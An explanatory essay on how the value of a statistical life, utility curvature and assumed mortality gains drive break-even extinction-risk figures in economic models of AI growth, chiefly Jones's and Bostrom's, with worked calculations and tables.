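# How US and global values of a life change the conclusions of AI growth-risk models

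## What do growth-risk models weigh, and where does the value of a life enter?

Growth-risk models are economic models that weigh the gains in consumption and survival that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring against the probability of a catastrophe, which in these models means that AI kills everyone. Economists use them to ask how large that probability could be with the gains still justifying the risk. The answer depends on inputs such as how fast AI would make people richer and, less obviously, how much a life is worth in money.

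The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked under what conditions society should continue with a technology that offers rapid growth but may also cause human extinction. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, later called this the Oppenheimer Question and asked what one-time chance of killing everyone you would accept if AI raised growth to 10% a year. To answer it, he uses a US value of a life, about $10 million. But the people whom AI might cure or kill live all over the world, and most of them are much poorer than the average American. How much that matters depends on how the model uses the $10 million.

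### What the $10 million measures

If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from a contaminated water supply, on average one of them will die from it. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per expected death avoided.

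Each person in this example has decided only whether $1,000 is a fair price for removing a very small risk. No one knows which of the 10,000 would have died, so no one has put a price on a particular life. If the victim were known to be one named woman, the VSL could not be used to estimate what she would pay to survive (probably everything she has) or what she would accept to die (probably no sum would be enough). The $1,000 also reflects what these people can afford, so a poorer group with the same wish to live would offer less.

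Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, reports that US agencies use figures of $10 million or more per life when they assess safety rules. He calculates that at $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. That risk is a hundred times the one in the example, and simple multiplication is only rough at that size because people run out of money to offer. Growth-risk models partly avoid this problem by using the VSL to set the shape of a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into well-being, and then comparing well-being with and without AI.

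### From a life to a year of life

Because the models run over time, they need a value for each year of life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of the 2024 article, spreads $10 million evenly over the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left to live, which values each year at $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year in his calibration, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of consumption. Jones rounds this to 6 and calls the ratio v. Below, v means the life-to-consumption ratio, which is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

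Even for Americans, the estimate of 6 for v is less certain than it looks. Dividing the $10 million evenly across the remaining years treats a year at age 79 as worth the same today as next year. An analyst who discounted later years at 3% would have to value each year at about $430,000 to reach the same $10 million, which would raise v to about 11. The result also depends on the consumption figure. In his later paper on spending, Jones uses $56,000 per person, which with the same $250,000 per year of life would put v at about 4.5.

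### How the model turns consumption into well-being

Jones uses a standard utility function, in which c is a person's yearly consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The exponent γ, the curvature, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1, known as logarithmic or log utility, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. With γ = 2 she gets a quarter as much, and with γ = 3 an eighth.

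The constant ū is there to make life better than death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative at every level of consumption, so without a constant even a billionaire would be better off dead. Adding ū lifts ordinary lives above zero, and the VSL determines how far. The link is the formula for v:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by it converts a year's well-being into units of consumption, and dividing again by c gives a multiple of the person's consumption. If every dollar brought the same well-being and ū were zero, v would equal 1. It exceeds 1 because the dollars that buy food and shelter are worth far more to a person than the last ones she spends, and someone who loses a year of life loses both kinds.

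Jones measures consumption so that today's US average equals 1, and chooses ū so that v equals 6 at that level. That gives ū = 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

For γ above 1, ū is also a ceiling on a year's utility, however much a person consumes. With γ = 2, the average American has a utility of 6 and could reach 7 with infinite wealth, a gain of one sixth. With γ = 3, the largest possible gain is one twelfth. The model's conclusions about AI are cautious mostly because utility can rise so little above 6.

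In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary for non-economists, Houlden (2024) relays the economist Phil Trammell's objection to a fixed ceiling on utility, ū. Infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If new products keep raising the best life that money can buy, ū should rise over time, and a fixed ū understates the value of growth. Jones prefers γ above 1 because log utility (γ = 1) implies that a society offered infinite consumption should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty, which he finds unappealing.

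### A first version: how long to run the AI

In the simpler of the working paper's two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries some yearly risk of killing everyone. Suppose the risk is 1%. Since a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, one more year of AI brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. (Both recur in every future year, so comparing one year is enough.) The gain is larger, so society keeps the AI running. As people get richer, the value of a life-year relative to consumption, v, rises, and so does the expected loss. Society should stop the AI when v reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk.

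With log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v rises from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction accumulates to 33%. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so the AI runs for four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the AI should never run with either curvature.

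Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The results also depend on the assumption that there is no growth without the AI. Houlden let the economy grow at 2% a year once the AI was off, and spread the risk over time. With near-log utility, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### The break-even risk

Jones's second model solves for the risk instead of assuming a value for it. Society chooses once whether to deploy the AI permanently or never deploy it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and mortality either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. There is a probability δ that everyone dies at the moment of deployment.

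Welfare, written U, is the utility of everyone alive, added up over all future years, with later years counting for less. Deployment is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

and the break-even risk is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones calls δ* the existential risk cutoff. Below it AI's expected benefits exceed its expected losses, and above it they fall short.

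Take the case of γ = 2. Jones's calibration counts each year 2% less than the one before, with one percentage point for ordinary mortality and one for impatience, net of new births. If everyone enjoyed the utility ceiling of 7 from today on, welfare per person now alive would be 7 / 0.02 = 350. People fall short of that ceiling by 1/c, a gap that is 1 today and shrinks as their consumption, c, grows. The discounted sum of this gap over the future is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI, when growth is 2%, and 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI, when growth is 10%. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The break-even risk for growing five times as fast forever is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

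If AI also halves mortality, each year counts only 1.5% less than the one before, so the ceiling is worth 7 / 0.015 = 466.7. The shortfall is 8.7, so welfare with AI rises to 458. The break-even risk becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

The working paper gives these break-even risks for three curvatures, with γ = 1.01 approximating log utility. The last two columns replace 10% growth with what Jones calls a singularity, an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

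| Curvature | 10% growth, mortality stays at 1% | 10% growth, mortality falls to 0.5% | Infinite consumption, mortality stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, mortality falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the first column, the break-even risk depends mainly on the curvature of utility. Moving from near-log utility to γ = 2 cuts it by a factor of seven. In the second column, the break-even risks for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are nearly equal, because most of the benefit no longer comes from consumption. At these two values of γ, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption adds at most about two percentage points to the break-even risk, while halving mortality adds about 24.

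Jones revised the model between the working paper and the journal. Houlden describes an early 2024 version that adds up whole lifetimes and lets society discount future generations at a different rate from the rate people apply to their own future. Jones's 2025 summary of the published article gives 33% for log utility, 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3, and about 25% when mortality halves, even with γ = 3. The published result for γ = 2 without a mortality benefit is therefore less than half the working paper's 4.9%, so anyone quoting the 4.9% should name the version. The gap between the cases with and without longer lives is, if anything, wider in the later version.

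### Why longer lives escape diminishing returns

The mortality benefit consists of the deaths from ordinary causes that AI averts if no catastrophe occurs. Jones says these gains matter so much because they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. If γ is 2 or 3, the tenth doubling of income adds almost no utility, but an extra year of life adds a full year's utility at the standard of living people have by then. In a rich future, that utility is close to its maximum. In the simpler model, a person's chance of surviving a given number of years depends only on the sum of the AI risk and the ordinary risk of death, so the split between the two makes no difference to her. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another analysis of the same trade-off, compares it to surgery in which the patient accepts a higher chance of dying on the table in exchange for many more years if the operation succeeds.

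A simple calculation, which Houlden draws from Jones's later version, shows why the figures cluster around 25%. It ignores growth and assumes that every year of life is equally good. With mortality at 1% and impatience at 1%, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving mortality raises that to 1 / 0.015 = 66.7. Someone offered the longer life at some risk of immediate death would break even at a risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. The calculation leaves out consumption, so the few extra points in the second column of the table for γ = 2 and 3 come from growth. Without impatience, a doubled lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

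Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the break-even risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2, the break-even risk without a mortality benefit drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, since future generations would lose everything in an extinction. With the benefit, it rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from population growth, as he holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. His 50% example shows that the effect does not depend on endless population growth. But the doubled lifespan in that example still doubles the number of people alive at any one time, which a planner who adds up everyone's well-being counts as a gain.

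These results rest on two large assumptions. The first is that mortality halves. Jones does not estimate how likely this is, but he reasons that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely also produce medical advances. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), quotes him on possible cures for cancer and heart disease. A life expectancy of 200 would require much more than those two cures. The second assumption is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this, and that their view could lead to lower break-even risks.

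### Where the US figure enters

The model assumes that everyone starts with the average American's consumption of $40,000 and has a v of 6. The catastrophe kills "every human", and each year of life lost is valued at about $250,000, whether the death is in Lagos or Los Angeles. The size of the population does not affect the results, so a reader could not tell from them that most of the people at stake are not Americans.

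In the worked example for γ = 2, welfare is measured per person now alive, in units of one year of average US consumption ($40,000). If AI halves mortality and no catastrophe follows, welfare rises from 325 to 458 units. Longer lives account for about 116 of the 133 units gained, or $4.7 million. The US value of a life first enters here, where it is used to value the deaths that AI averts.

The value of a life also determines how much weight the deaths in the catastrophe receive. The loss is the full 458 units, about $18 million per person, because the catastrophe destroys the long and rich future as well as the present one. The break-even risk of 29% is 133 divided by 458, so the US value of a life affects both numbers.

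The remaining 17 units, some $670,000 per person, are the gain from faster growth. Comparing them with the other two amounts requires an exchange rate between lives and consumption, which is the third use of the US figure. With v at 6, a year of life trades for six years of average US consumption, and this rate alone determines how much extra wealth makes up for a given risk of death. The rate may differ in other countries, because in Jones's formula v falls as consumption falls. According to SIEPR, Jones infers that people in poorer countries might accept more risk from AI if it greatly raised their living standards, since an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

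## When does the value placed on a life cancel out?

In Jones's model, the US value of a life prices both the deaths that AI averts and the deaths it might cause. These two uses can offset each other. Suppose AI averts D deaths if it goes well and kills N people if it goes badly, which happens with probability δ. If every life has the same money value, V, AI breaks even when the expected benefit equals the expected loss:

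(1 − δ) × D × V = δ × N × V

V multiplies both sides and drops out. The break-even risk is

δ = D / (D + N)

Take a world of 8 billion people in which AI would avert 160 million deaths, or 2% of the population. At the 170,000 deaths a day that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that is a little over two and a half years of deaths worldwide. The break-even risk is 160 million divided by 8.16 billion, or about 2%. (It is exactly 2% for an analyst who leaves the 160 million out of the catastrophe's toll, since they would have died without AI anyway.)

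Doubling V doubles both sides, so the break-even risk stays the same. Much larger changes in V also cancel out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how humans might lose control of AI, estimates the cost of human extinction in two ways, one of which uses a value of $50,000 per life from a 2004 book by Richard Posner. At that value, the 160 million averted deaths are worth $8 trillion and the 8 billion lives at risk are worth $400 trillion. At the US value of $10 million, the averted deaths are worth $1.6 quadrillion and the lives at risk are worth $80 quadrillion. The break-even risk is about 2% in both cases, even though the US value is 200 times larger.

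The playbook's other method sets the cost of extinction equal to the world's total wealth, $487 trillion. An analyst who used that figure for the catastrophe and $10 million for each averted death would find that AI breaks even at a risk of 77%. The calculation assumes the same world and the same deaths as before, so the whole jump from 2% to 77% comes from valuing the lives AI saves differently from the lives it ends.

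### The part of Jones's formula that contains no price

AI can only postpone deaths, and Jones's model counts the years that people gain. His equation for the break-even risk is simplest in the singularity case, where AI brings infinite consumption at once. It then splits into two parts that add up to δ*:

Mortality part = 1 − (ρ − b + m_ai) / (ρ − b + m_0)

Consumption part = [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)] × (ρ − b + m_ai) / (ρ − b + m_0 + (γ − 1)g_0)

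Here ρ is the rate of impatience, b is the birth rate, m_0 and m_ai are yearly mortality without and with AI, and g_0 is growth without AI. The split holds for γ above 1. Only the consumption part contains v, the life-to-consumption ratio.

The US value of a life enters through ū, the ceiling on a year's utility. With infinite consumption everyone reaches that ceiling, so welfare per person with AI is ū / (ρ − b + m_ai). Without AI, welfare is ū / (ρ − b + m_0) minus a shortfall, because people live below the ceiling. The break-even risk depends on welfare without AI divided by welfare with AI. ū cancels from the main term of this ratio, leaving only a ratio of discounted lifespans, but it remains in the shortfall term, which reflects lower consumption.

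With ρ − b at 1% and mortality halved from 1% to 0.5%, the mortality part is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, whether v is 2, 6 or 60. With v at 6, the consumption part adds 5.4 percentage points when γ is 2 and 1.9 points when γ is 3, which gives the totals of 30.4% and 26.9% in Jones's results. The consumption part cannot be negative, so no value of life brings the break-even risk below 25% in this case. With 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the equation does not separate as cleanly into these two parts, but the mortality part still dominates.

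If AI does not reduce mortality, the mortality part is zero and the entire break-even risk depends on v. Someone who objects to valuing every life on Earth at $10 million therefore has good reason to distrust the 7.1% that Jones gets in that case with γ = 2, but much less reason to distrust the 25%.

That 25% still rests on the assumed fall in mortality and on the discount rate. With ρ − b at zero it rises to 50%, the same as in Jones's example of a doubled lifespan. There, N people are born each year, each lives for LE years with a constant yearly utility u(c), and nobody discounts the future. Welfare is

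W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling life expectancy makes up for halving the chance of survival. Utility, u(c), multiplies welfare both with and without AI, so it cancels out. The break-even risk would therefore be 50% whether people were subsistence farmers or millionaires, as long as their lives were worth living.

In Jones's model of how long to run the AI, by contrast, v does not cancel, because the loss is in lives and the gain is in consumption.

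### Counting years instead of dollars

Bostrom's paper needs no money price at all. In its simplest version, society either launches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) immediately or never launches it. The measure of success is the average number of years that people now alive can still expect to live. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left. If the launch goes well they have 1,400, and if it goes badly everyone dies at once. Launching at a risk x raises life expectancy as long as

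(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The 40 years is a world figure, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years is based on rich countries, where healthy people in their early twenties have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. Someone who kept that risk for life would live another 1,400 years on average. Applying this figure to the whole world assumes that superintelligence would bring everyone to that level of risk, which depends on how widely medicine is distributed as well as how good it is.

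A smaller medical gain changes the result a great deal. If people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, the break-even risk is 33%. The general rule uses the yearly risk of death before and after launch, m_0 and m_1, and a quality weight for a year of life before and after, q_0 and q_1:

x < 1 − (q_0 × m_1) / (q_1 × m_0)

A price per life-year would multiply q_0 and q_1, the quality of a year now and after launch, equally, so it would cancel. The ratio of q_1 to q_0 still affects the result. If a year after launch is twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk in the 60-year case rises from 33% to 67%, and if it is ten times as good, to 93%. Living standards can therefore affect the result through the quality weights, even though the model has no dollars in it. Someone who is hungry today could reasonably expect a larger improvement than someone who is comfortable.

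Discounting also matters. In Bostrom's tables for a 3% discount rate and no progress in safety research, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. Under the same assumptions, the break-even risk is about 44%, because discounting reduces 40 expected years of life to 18 and 1,400 to 33.

In every case so far, the break-even risk is the years gained divided by the years people would have with AI:

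| Case | Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, mortality part, discounted | 50 | 66.7 | 25% |
| Jones, doubled lifespan, no discounting | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, modest gain | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, large gain | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| The large gain, discounted at 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |

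The range from 25% to 97% comes entirely from different guesses about longevity and different treatments of the future. Replacing the US value of a life with any other would not change the table.

All five rows assume that twice as many (discounted) years are twice as good. Bostrom doubts that people value years this way. He expects that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Jones's example breaks even at exactly this coin flip, without the $10,000. To reflect this reluctance, Bostrom gives later years less weight, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. This curvature implies that a lifespan of L years is worth L to the power 0.74. Doubling it then justifies a 40% risk of death instead of 50%, and the undiscounted 97% falls to 93%. A common money value would still cancel, but an analyst could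 no longer assign the same money value to each year of a person's life.

### When one side is not lives

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines a case where the two sides have no common unit. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. His numbers follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he presents them as that group's judgments, not as estimates. In the scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

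One policy in Gan's paper puts all computing power into safety research for a year. The laboratory then follows its original development schedule a year late and gives safety research any computing power that development does not need. Under a pessimistic assumption about how well safety research works, the policy cuts the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Gan reports the two results side by side and states that he does not convert risk into service value. He also does not reduce the value of future services for the chance that a catastrophe prevents them.

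The value placed on a life doesn't affect the choice between two policies when one has both a lower risk and a smaller loss of services. Under Gan's central assumption about safety research, the policy that keeps monthly risk under his chosen limit with the smallest loss of services leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services. A policy that spends less on safety after the first year leaves a 9% risk, and customers lose 4.7%.

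The year-long safety policy is harder to compare with the policy that reduces services least. Under the central assumption, the year-long policy leaves a risk of only 2% but reduces services by 13%. Choosing it over the other policy means giving up another 9% of services to lower the risk by 6 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much consumption people would give up for safety, which may well differ between rich and poor countries.

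### What has to hold for the price to cancel

The 77% result above came from using two prices. In general, if the people whom AI saves have an average value V_s and the people whom the catastrophe kills have an average value V_k, the break-even risk is

δ = (D × V_s) / (D × V_s + N × V_k)

Only the ratio of V_s to V_k matters. The ratio is 1 if every life has the same value. It is also 1 if values differ by country, provided that AI saves the same mix of people as the catastrophe would kill. Suppose a fifth of the world's people have lives valued at $10 million and the rest at $1 million, for an average of $2.8 million. If AI averts deaths in the same proportions, its benefits also average $2.8 million per death averted, and the break-even risk in the 2% example stays at about 2%. Valuing everyone at $10 million multiplies both the benefit and the loss by about 3.6, so the break-even risk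 doesn't change. If the benefits went mainly to one of the two groups, the averages would differ and the values would affect the break-even risk.

The mortality part of Jones's model meets this condition because everyone in the model is alike and receives the same medical benefit. His 25% result therefore applies to a world where AI's cures reach all countries equally.

The gains and losses also need to be measured in the same unit. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, so averting their deaths may add fewer years than the average person has left. In the 2% example, suppose the people AI saves would live another 12 years, while the average person has 40 years to lose in a catastrophe. AI then adds 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 years of life per person in the population if it goes well, and the catastrophe destroys 40. The break-even risk is 0.24 / 40.24, or 0.6%, less than a third of the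 2% that came from counting deaths.

The price of a life-year still cancels in this calculation, whether it is $250,000 or $2,500. The answer changed because the calculation values years instead of lives. Giving a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old the same VSL produces a break-even risk of 2%, while giving each of their remaining years the same value produces 0.6%. If AI mostly saved children with 60 years ahead of them, counting years would raise the break-even risk to 2.9%. Mixing the two methods, by valuing averted deaths per life and the catastrophe per year, would give a result with no clear meaning.

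Counting years treats countries differently, but the differences are much smaller than differences in income. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. People in rich countries also have more years left on average, but this gap is narrower because poor countries have younger populations.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths it contains?

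All of these calculations value extinction by adding up individual losses. Jones's planner therefore treats a 10% chance of losing everyone the same as the certain loss of 10% of the population, though Jones concedes that many people reject this view.

Bostrom's model has the same feature. He writes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would also break even if it gave the surviving 3% another 1,400 years each. Most people would call that an atrocity, but anyone who cares whether humanity continues has a reason to prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

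A VSL cannot settle the matter, because it measures only what people would pay for their own safety, and their own risk is the same in both of Jones's cases. Any further loss from extinction must come from another source of value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a similar point about risk analysis, which calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of an event by the average loss if it happens. The formula is correct, but it "does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future".

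In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper for counting only people who are alive today, a limit that Bostrom states openly. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves that concern out. He doubts, too, that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. In his view, a launch would need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That requirement would apply whatever the calculation found, so changing the value of a life would not affect it.

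The future-generations objection is weaker against Jones, whose welfare total includes people not yet born. Counting them does not lower the break-even risk in his 50% example, because they too would live twice as long if AI succeeded. A critic who wants a lower break-even risk has to argue either that AI's benefits to later generations are small compared with the value of their existence, or that the end of humanity is a loss beyond the losses of all the people involved.

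Either argument can lower the break-even risk without making it depend on the price of a life. Suppose extinction is k times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. The break-even risk becomes D / (D + k × N), which still does not contain V. If k is 10, the 2% in the earlier example falls to 0.2%. Haggstrom quotes a much larger estimate from Bostrom's own 2013 work, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That makes extinction at least as bad as 10 million billion deaths, over a million times the present population. If AI's only benefit were the 160 million averted deaths, the break-even risk would be no more than about 1 in 60 million, whatever the price of a life.

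The value placed on a life no longer cancels out if the extra loss is a fixed sum of money. For example, an analyst might add the world's $487 trillion of wealth to the value of the lives lost. At $10 million per life, this adds less than 1% to the total loss, and the break-even risk stays just under 2%. At $50,000 per life, the added wealth exceeds the value of all the lives, and the break-even risk falls to 0.9%.

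## How does a higher or lower value of life change the weight of consumption gains?

The world's wealth did not cancel out in the last example because it is measured in money, while the rest of the comparison is in lives. Faster growth raises the same problem because it gives people more to consume. To weigh that gain against a risk of death, an analyst has to know how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. Jones sets this number, the life-to-consumption ratio v, at 6 for the average American.

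Suppose AI raises a woman's consumption by 10% for one year. If a year of her life is worth v years of consumption, the gain is worth 10%/v of a year of life. At v = 6 that is 1.7% of a year, or about six days. At v = 2 it is 5%, or 18 days. She would therefore give up less of her life for the same extra consumption at the higher v. Averted deaths and deaths in a catastrophe are already counted in years of life, so their value in those units doesn't depend on v. A higher v therefore makes consumption gains count for less relative to both.

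### Break-even risks at five values of v

The effect is easiest to calculate in Jones's singularity case, where AI immediately brings infinite consumption. The calculations below change v and keep his other parameters at 2% growth without AI, 1% mortality, and a 1% discount rate before adding mortality.

When γ = 2, the ceiling on a year's utility, ū, is v + 1, so it is 4 when v = 3. If AI brings infinite consumption but no mortality benefit, everyone reaches this ceiling at once. Each year counts 2% less than the one before, so welfare per person is 4 / 0.02 = 200. Without AI, the discounted sum of people's shortfall from the ceiling is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare is 200 − 25 = 175. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 175/200, or 12.5%.

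At v = 6 the ceiling is 7, and the totals are 350 with infinite consumption and 325 without it. Infinite consumption adds 25, as it did at the lower v, but a catastrophe would now destroy 350 instead of 200. The break-even risk therefore falls to 25/350, or 7.1%.

If AI also halves mortality, each year counts only 1.5% less than the one before. At v = 3, welfare with AI becomes 4 / 0.015 = 266.7, and the break-even risk is 1 − 175/266.7, or 34.4%.

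The table repeats these steps for other values. The row for v = 6 reproduces Jones's own results, and the other rows are recalculations from his formula. The second column shows the value of a life that goes with each v for someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left. (For a poorer person, the same v goes with a smaller sum.)

| v | Value of a life at US consumption | γ = 2, mortality stays at 1% | γ = 2, mortality halves | γ = 3, mortality stays at 1% | γ = 3, mortality halves |
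|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 million | 25% | 43.8% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | $3.2 million | 16.7% | 37.5% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 3 | $4.8 million | 12.5% | 34.4% | 4.8% | 28.6% |
| 6 | $9.6 million | 7.1% | 30.4% | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| 10 | $16 million | 4.5% | 28.4% | 1.6% | 26.2% |

The table starts at 1 because v probably cannot be lower. Jones credits the economist Sherwin Rosen with the argument that a person would give up a year's consumption to live through that year, since she would consume nothing if she were dead.

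When growth is the only benefit, raising v from 1 to 10 cuts the break-even risk more than fivefold for γ = 2 and sevenfold for γ = 3. When mortality also halves, the same change lowers the break-even risk from 43.8% to 28.4% for γ = 2. It never falls below 25%, however high v is, because longer lives alone account for that much.

This pattern also holds without infinite consumption. With 10% growth, γ = 2 and no mortality benefit, the break-even risk falls from 18% at v = 1 to 3.1% at v = 10.

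These differences are large enough to matter at the risks that AI researchers report. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers whose median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The survey's questions may not match the model's one-time chance that everyone dies, so the estimates give only a rough sense of scale. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption as the only benefit, a 10% risk is worth taking if v is below 4, and a 5% risk is worth taking if v is below 9. At the US value of 6, the 5% risk is therefore worth taking but the 10% risk is not. If mortality also halves, both risks are worth taking at every v in the table.

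Even then, v can change the conclusion if the risk is high enough. With γ = 2 and mortality halved, a 35% risk is worth taking at v = 2 but not at v = 3.

### How large the mortality benefit has to be

If mortality falls by less than half, the break-even risk is lower and depends more on v. The next table shows the break-even risk, again recalculated, for different falls in mortality from 1% a year, still with γ = 2 and infinite consumption.

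| Fall in mortality | Life expectancy | v = 1 | v = 6 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 25% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| A tenth | 111 years | 28.8% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| A quarter | 133 years | 34.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| A half | 200 years | 43.8% | 30.4% | 28.4% |

The break-even risk depends less on v when mortality falls further. It is three times as high at v = 1 as at v = 10 if mortality falls by a tenth, but only one and a half times as high if mortality falls by half. For example, a 10% risk is worth taking at v = 6 but not at v = 10 if mortality falls by a tenth, and is worth taking at all three values of v if mortality falls by a quarter.

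At v = 6, a 14% fall in mortality with growth still at 2% justifies as much risk as infinite consumption with no fall in mortality. At v = 1, the fall would have to be about 44%. So an analyst who uses the US value can treat AI mainly as a medical technology even if its medical benefits are modest, while one who uses a much lower v has to consider growth more carefully.

### A verdict that flips

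Jones's simpler model, in which society decides how long to run the AI, has no mortality benefit, and whether to switch the AI on depends only on v.

If a year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and kills everyone with probability δ, the expected loss is δ × v in units of consumption. The AI is worth running as long as

v < g / δ

and society should stop when v = g/δ. At 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the limit is 5, which is why society should never switch the AI on if v is 6. With v = 4, the expected loss is only 8% of consumption for a gain of 10%, and it should.

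This conclusion reverses even if the value of a life stays at $10 million. With the higher consumption figure from Jones's later paper, v is about 4.5, which is below the limit.

At v = 4, however, running the AI may be justified only for a short time. As people get richer, v rises towards 5, at a rate that depends on the curvature of utility. The AI runs for ten years with log utility, at a total extinction risk of 18%, but for less than two years with γ = 2, at a risk of 3.6%.

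If growth is 10% and v is between 1 and 10, an AI with a yearly risk below 1% is always worth switching on, and one with a yearly risk above 10% never is. The decision depends on v only when the yearly risk is between 1% and 10%.

Two of Houlden's extensions change the limit. One lets AI raise population growth while it runs, for instance through better medicine. New people directly offset the risk of losing existing ones, so the limit becomes g / (δ − n), where n is the extra population growth. With a 2% yearly risk, 1% population growth would raise the limit from 5 to 10, and an AI that was not worth running at v = 6 would become worth running. If n exceeded δ, another year of AI would be worthwhile at any v. These results depend on counting an additional person as a full gain, which many people would dispute.

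The other extension lets the economy grow at 2% a year after the AI is off. Only 8 of the 10 percentage points of growth are then due to AI, and a catastrophe would also destroy the growth that would have happened without it. With log utility and a 4% discount rate, the limit works out as

(10% − 2%) / 2% − 2% / 4% = 3.5

At v = 4, the AI is again not worth switching on. The conclusion still reverses as v changes, but at a lower value of v.

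### Comparing v with curvature

Curvature, γ, has no effect on the decision to switch the AI on in the simple model, since that depends only on today's v. It matters for how long to run it. In the break-even model the two parameters work together. In the singularity case, the consumption part of the break-even risk contains them as a product:

1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v]

Doubling v therefore has the same effect on this term as doubling γ − 1. A higher curvature γ also means that ordinary 2% growth would close more of the gap to the ceiling without AI, which leaves less for AI to add.

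With Jones's other parameters, lowering v from 6 to 2 at γ = 2 has exactly the same effect as lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 at v = 6. Either change raises the break-even risk to 16.7% without a mortality benefit and to 37.5% if mortality halves. Raising γ from 2 to 3 has the same effect as raising v from 6 to 18.5, which would value an American life at almost $30 million.

Someone who is unsure about both should worry most about γ if values close to 1 are still possible. At v = 6, infinite consumption without a mortality benefit justifies a risk of 93% for γ = 1.01 and 2.6% for γ = 3, a 36-fold difference. For γ = 1.01, by contrast, raising v from 1 to 10 only lowers the break-even risk from 98% to 90%, because nearly unlimited utility outweighs almost any price on a life. (With log utility and 10% growth, v matters more: the same change lowers the break-even risk from 67% to 27%.)

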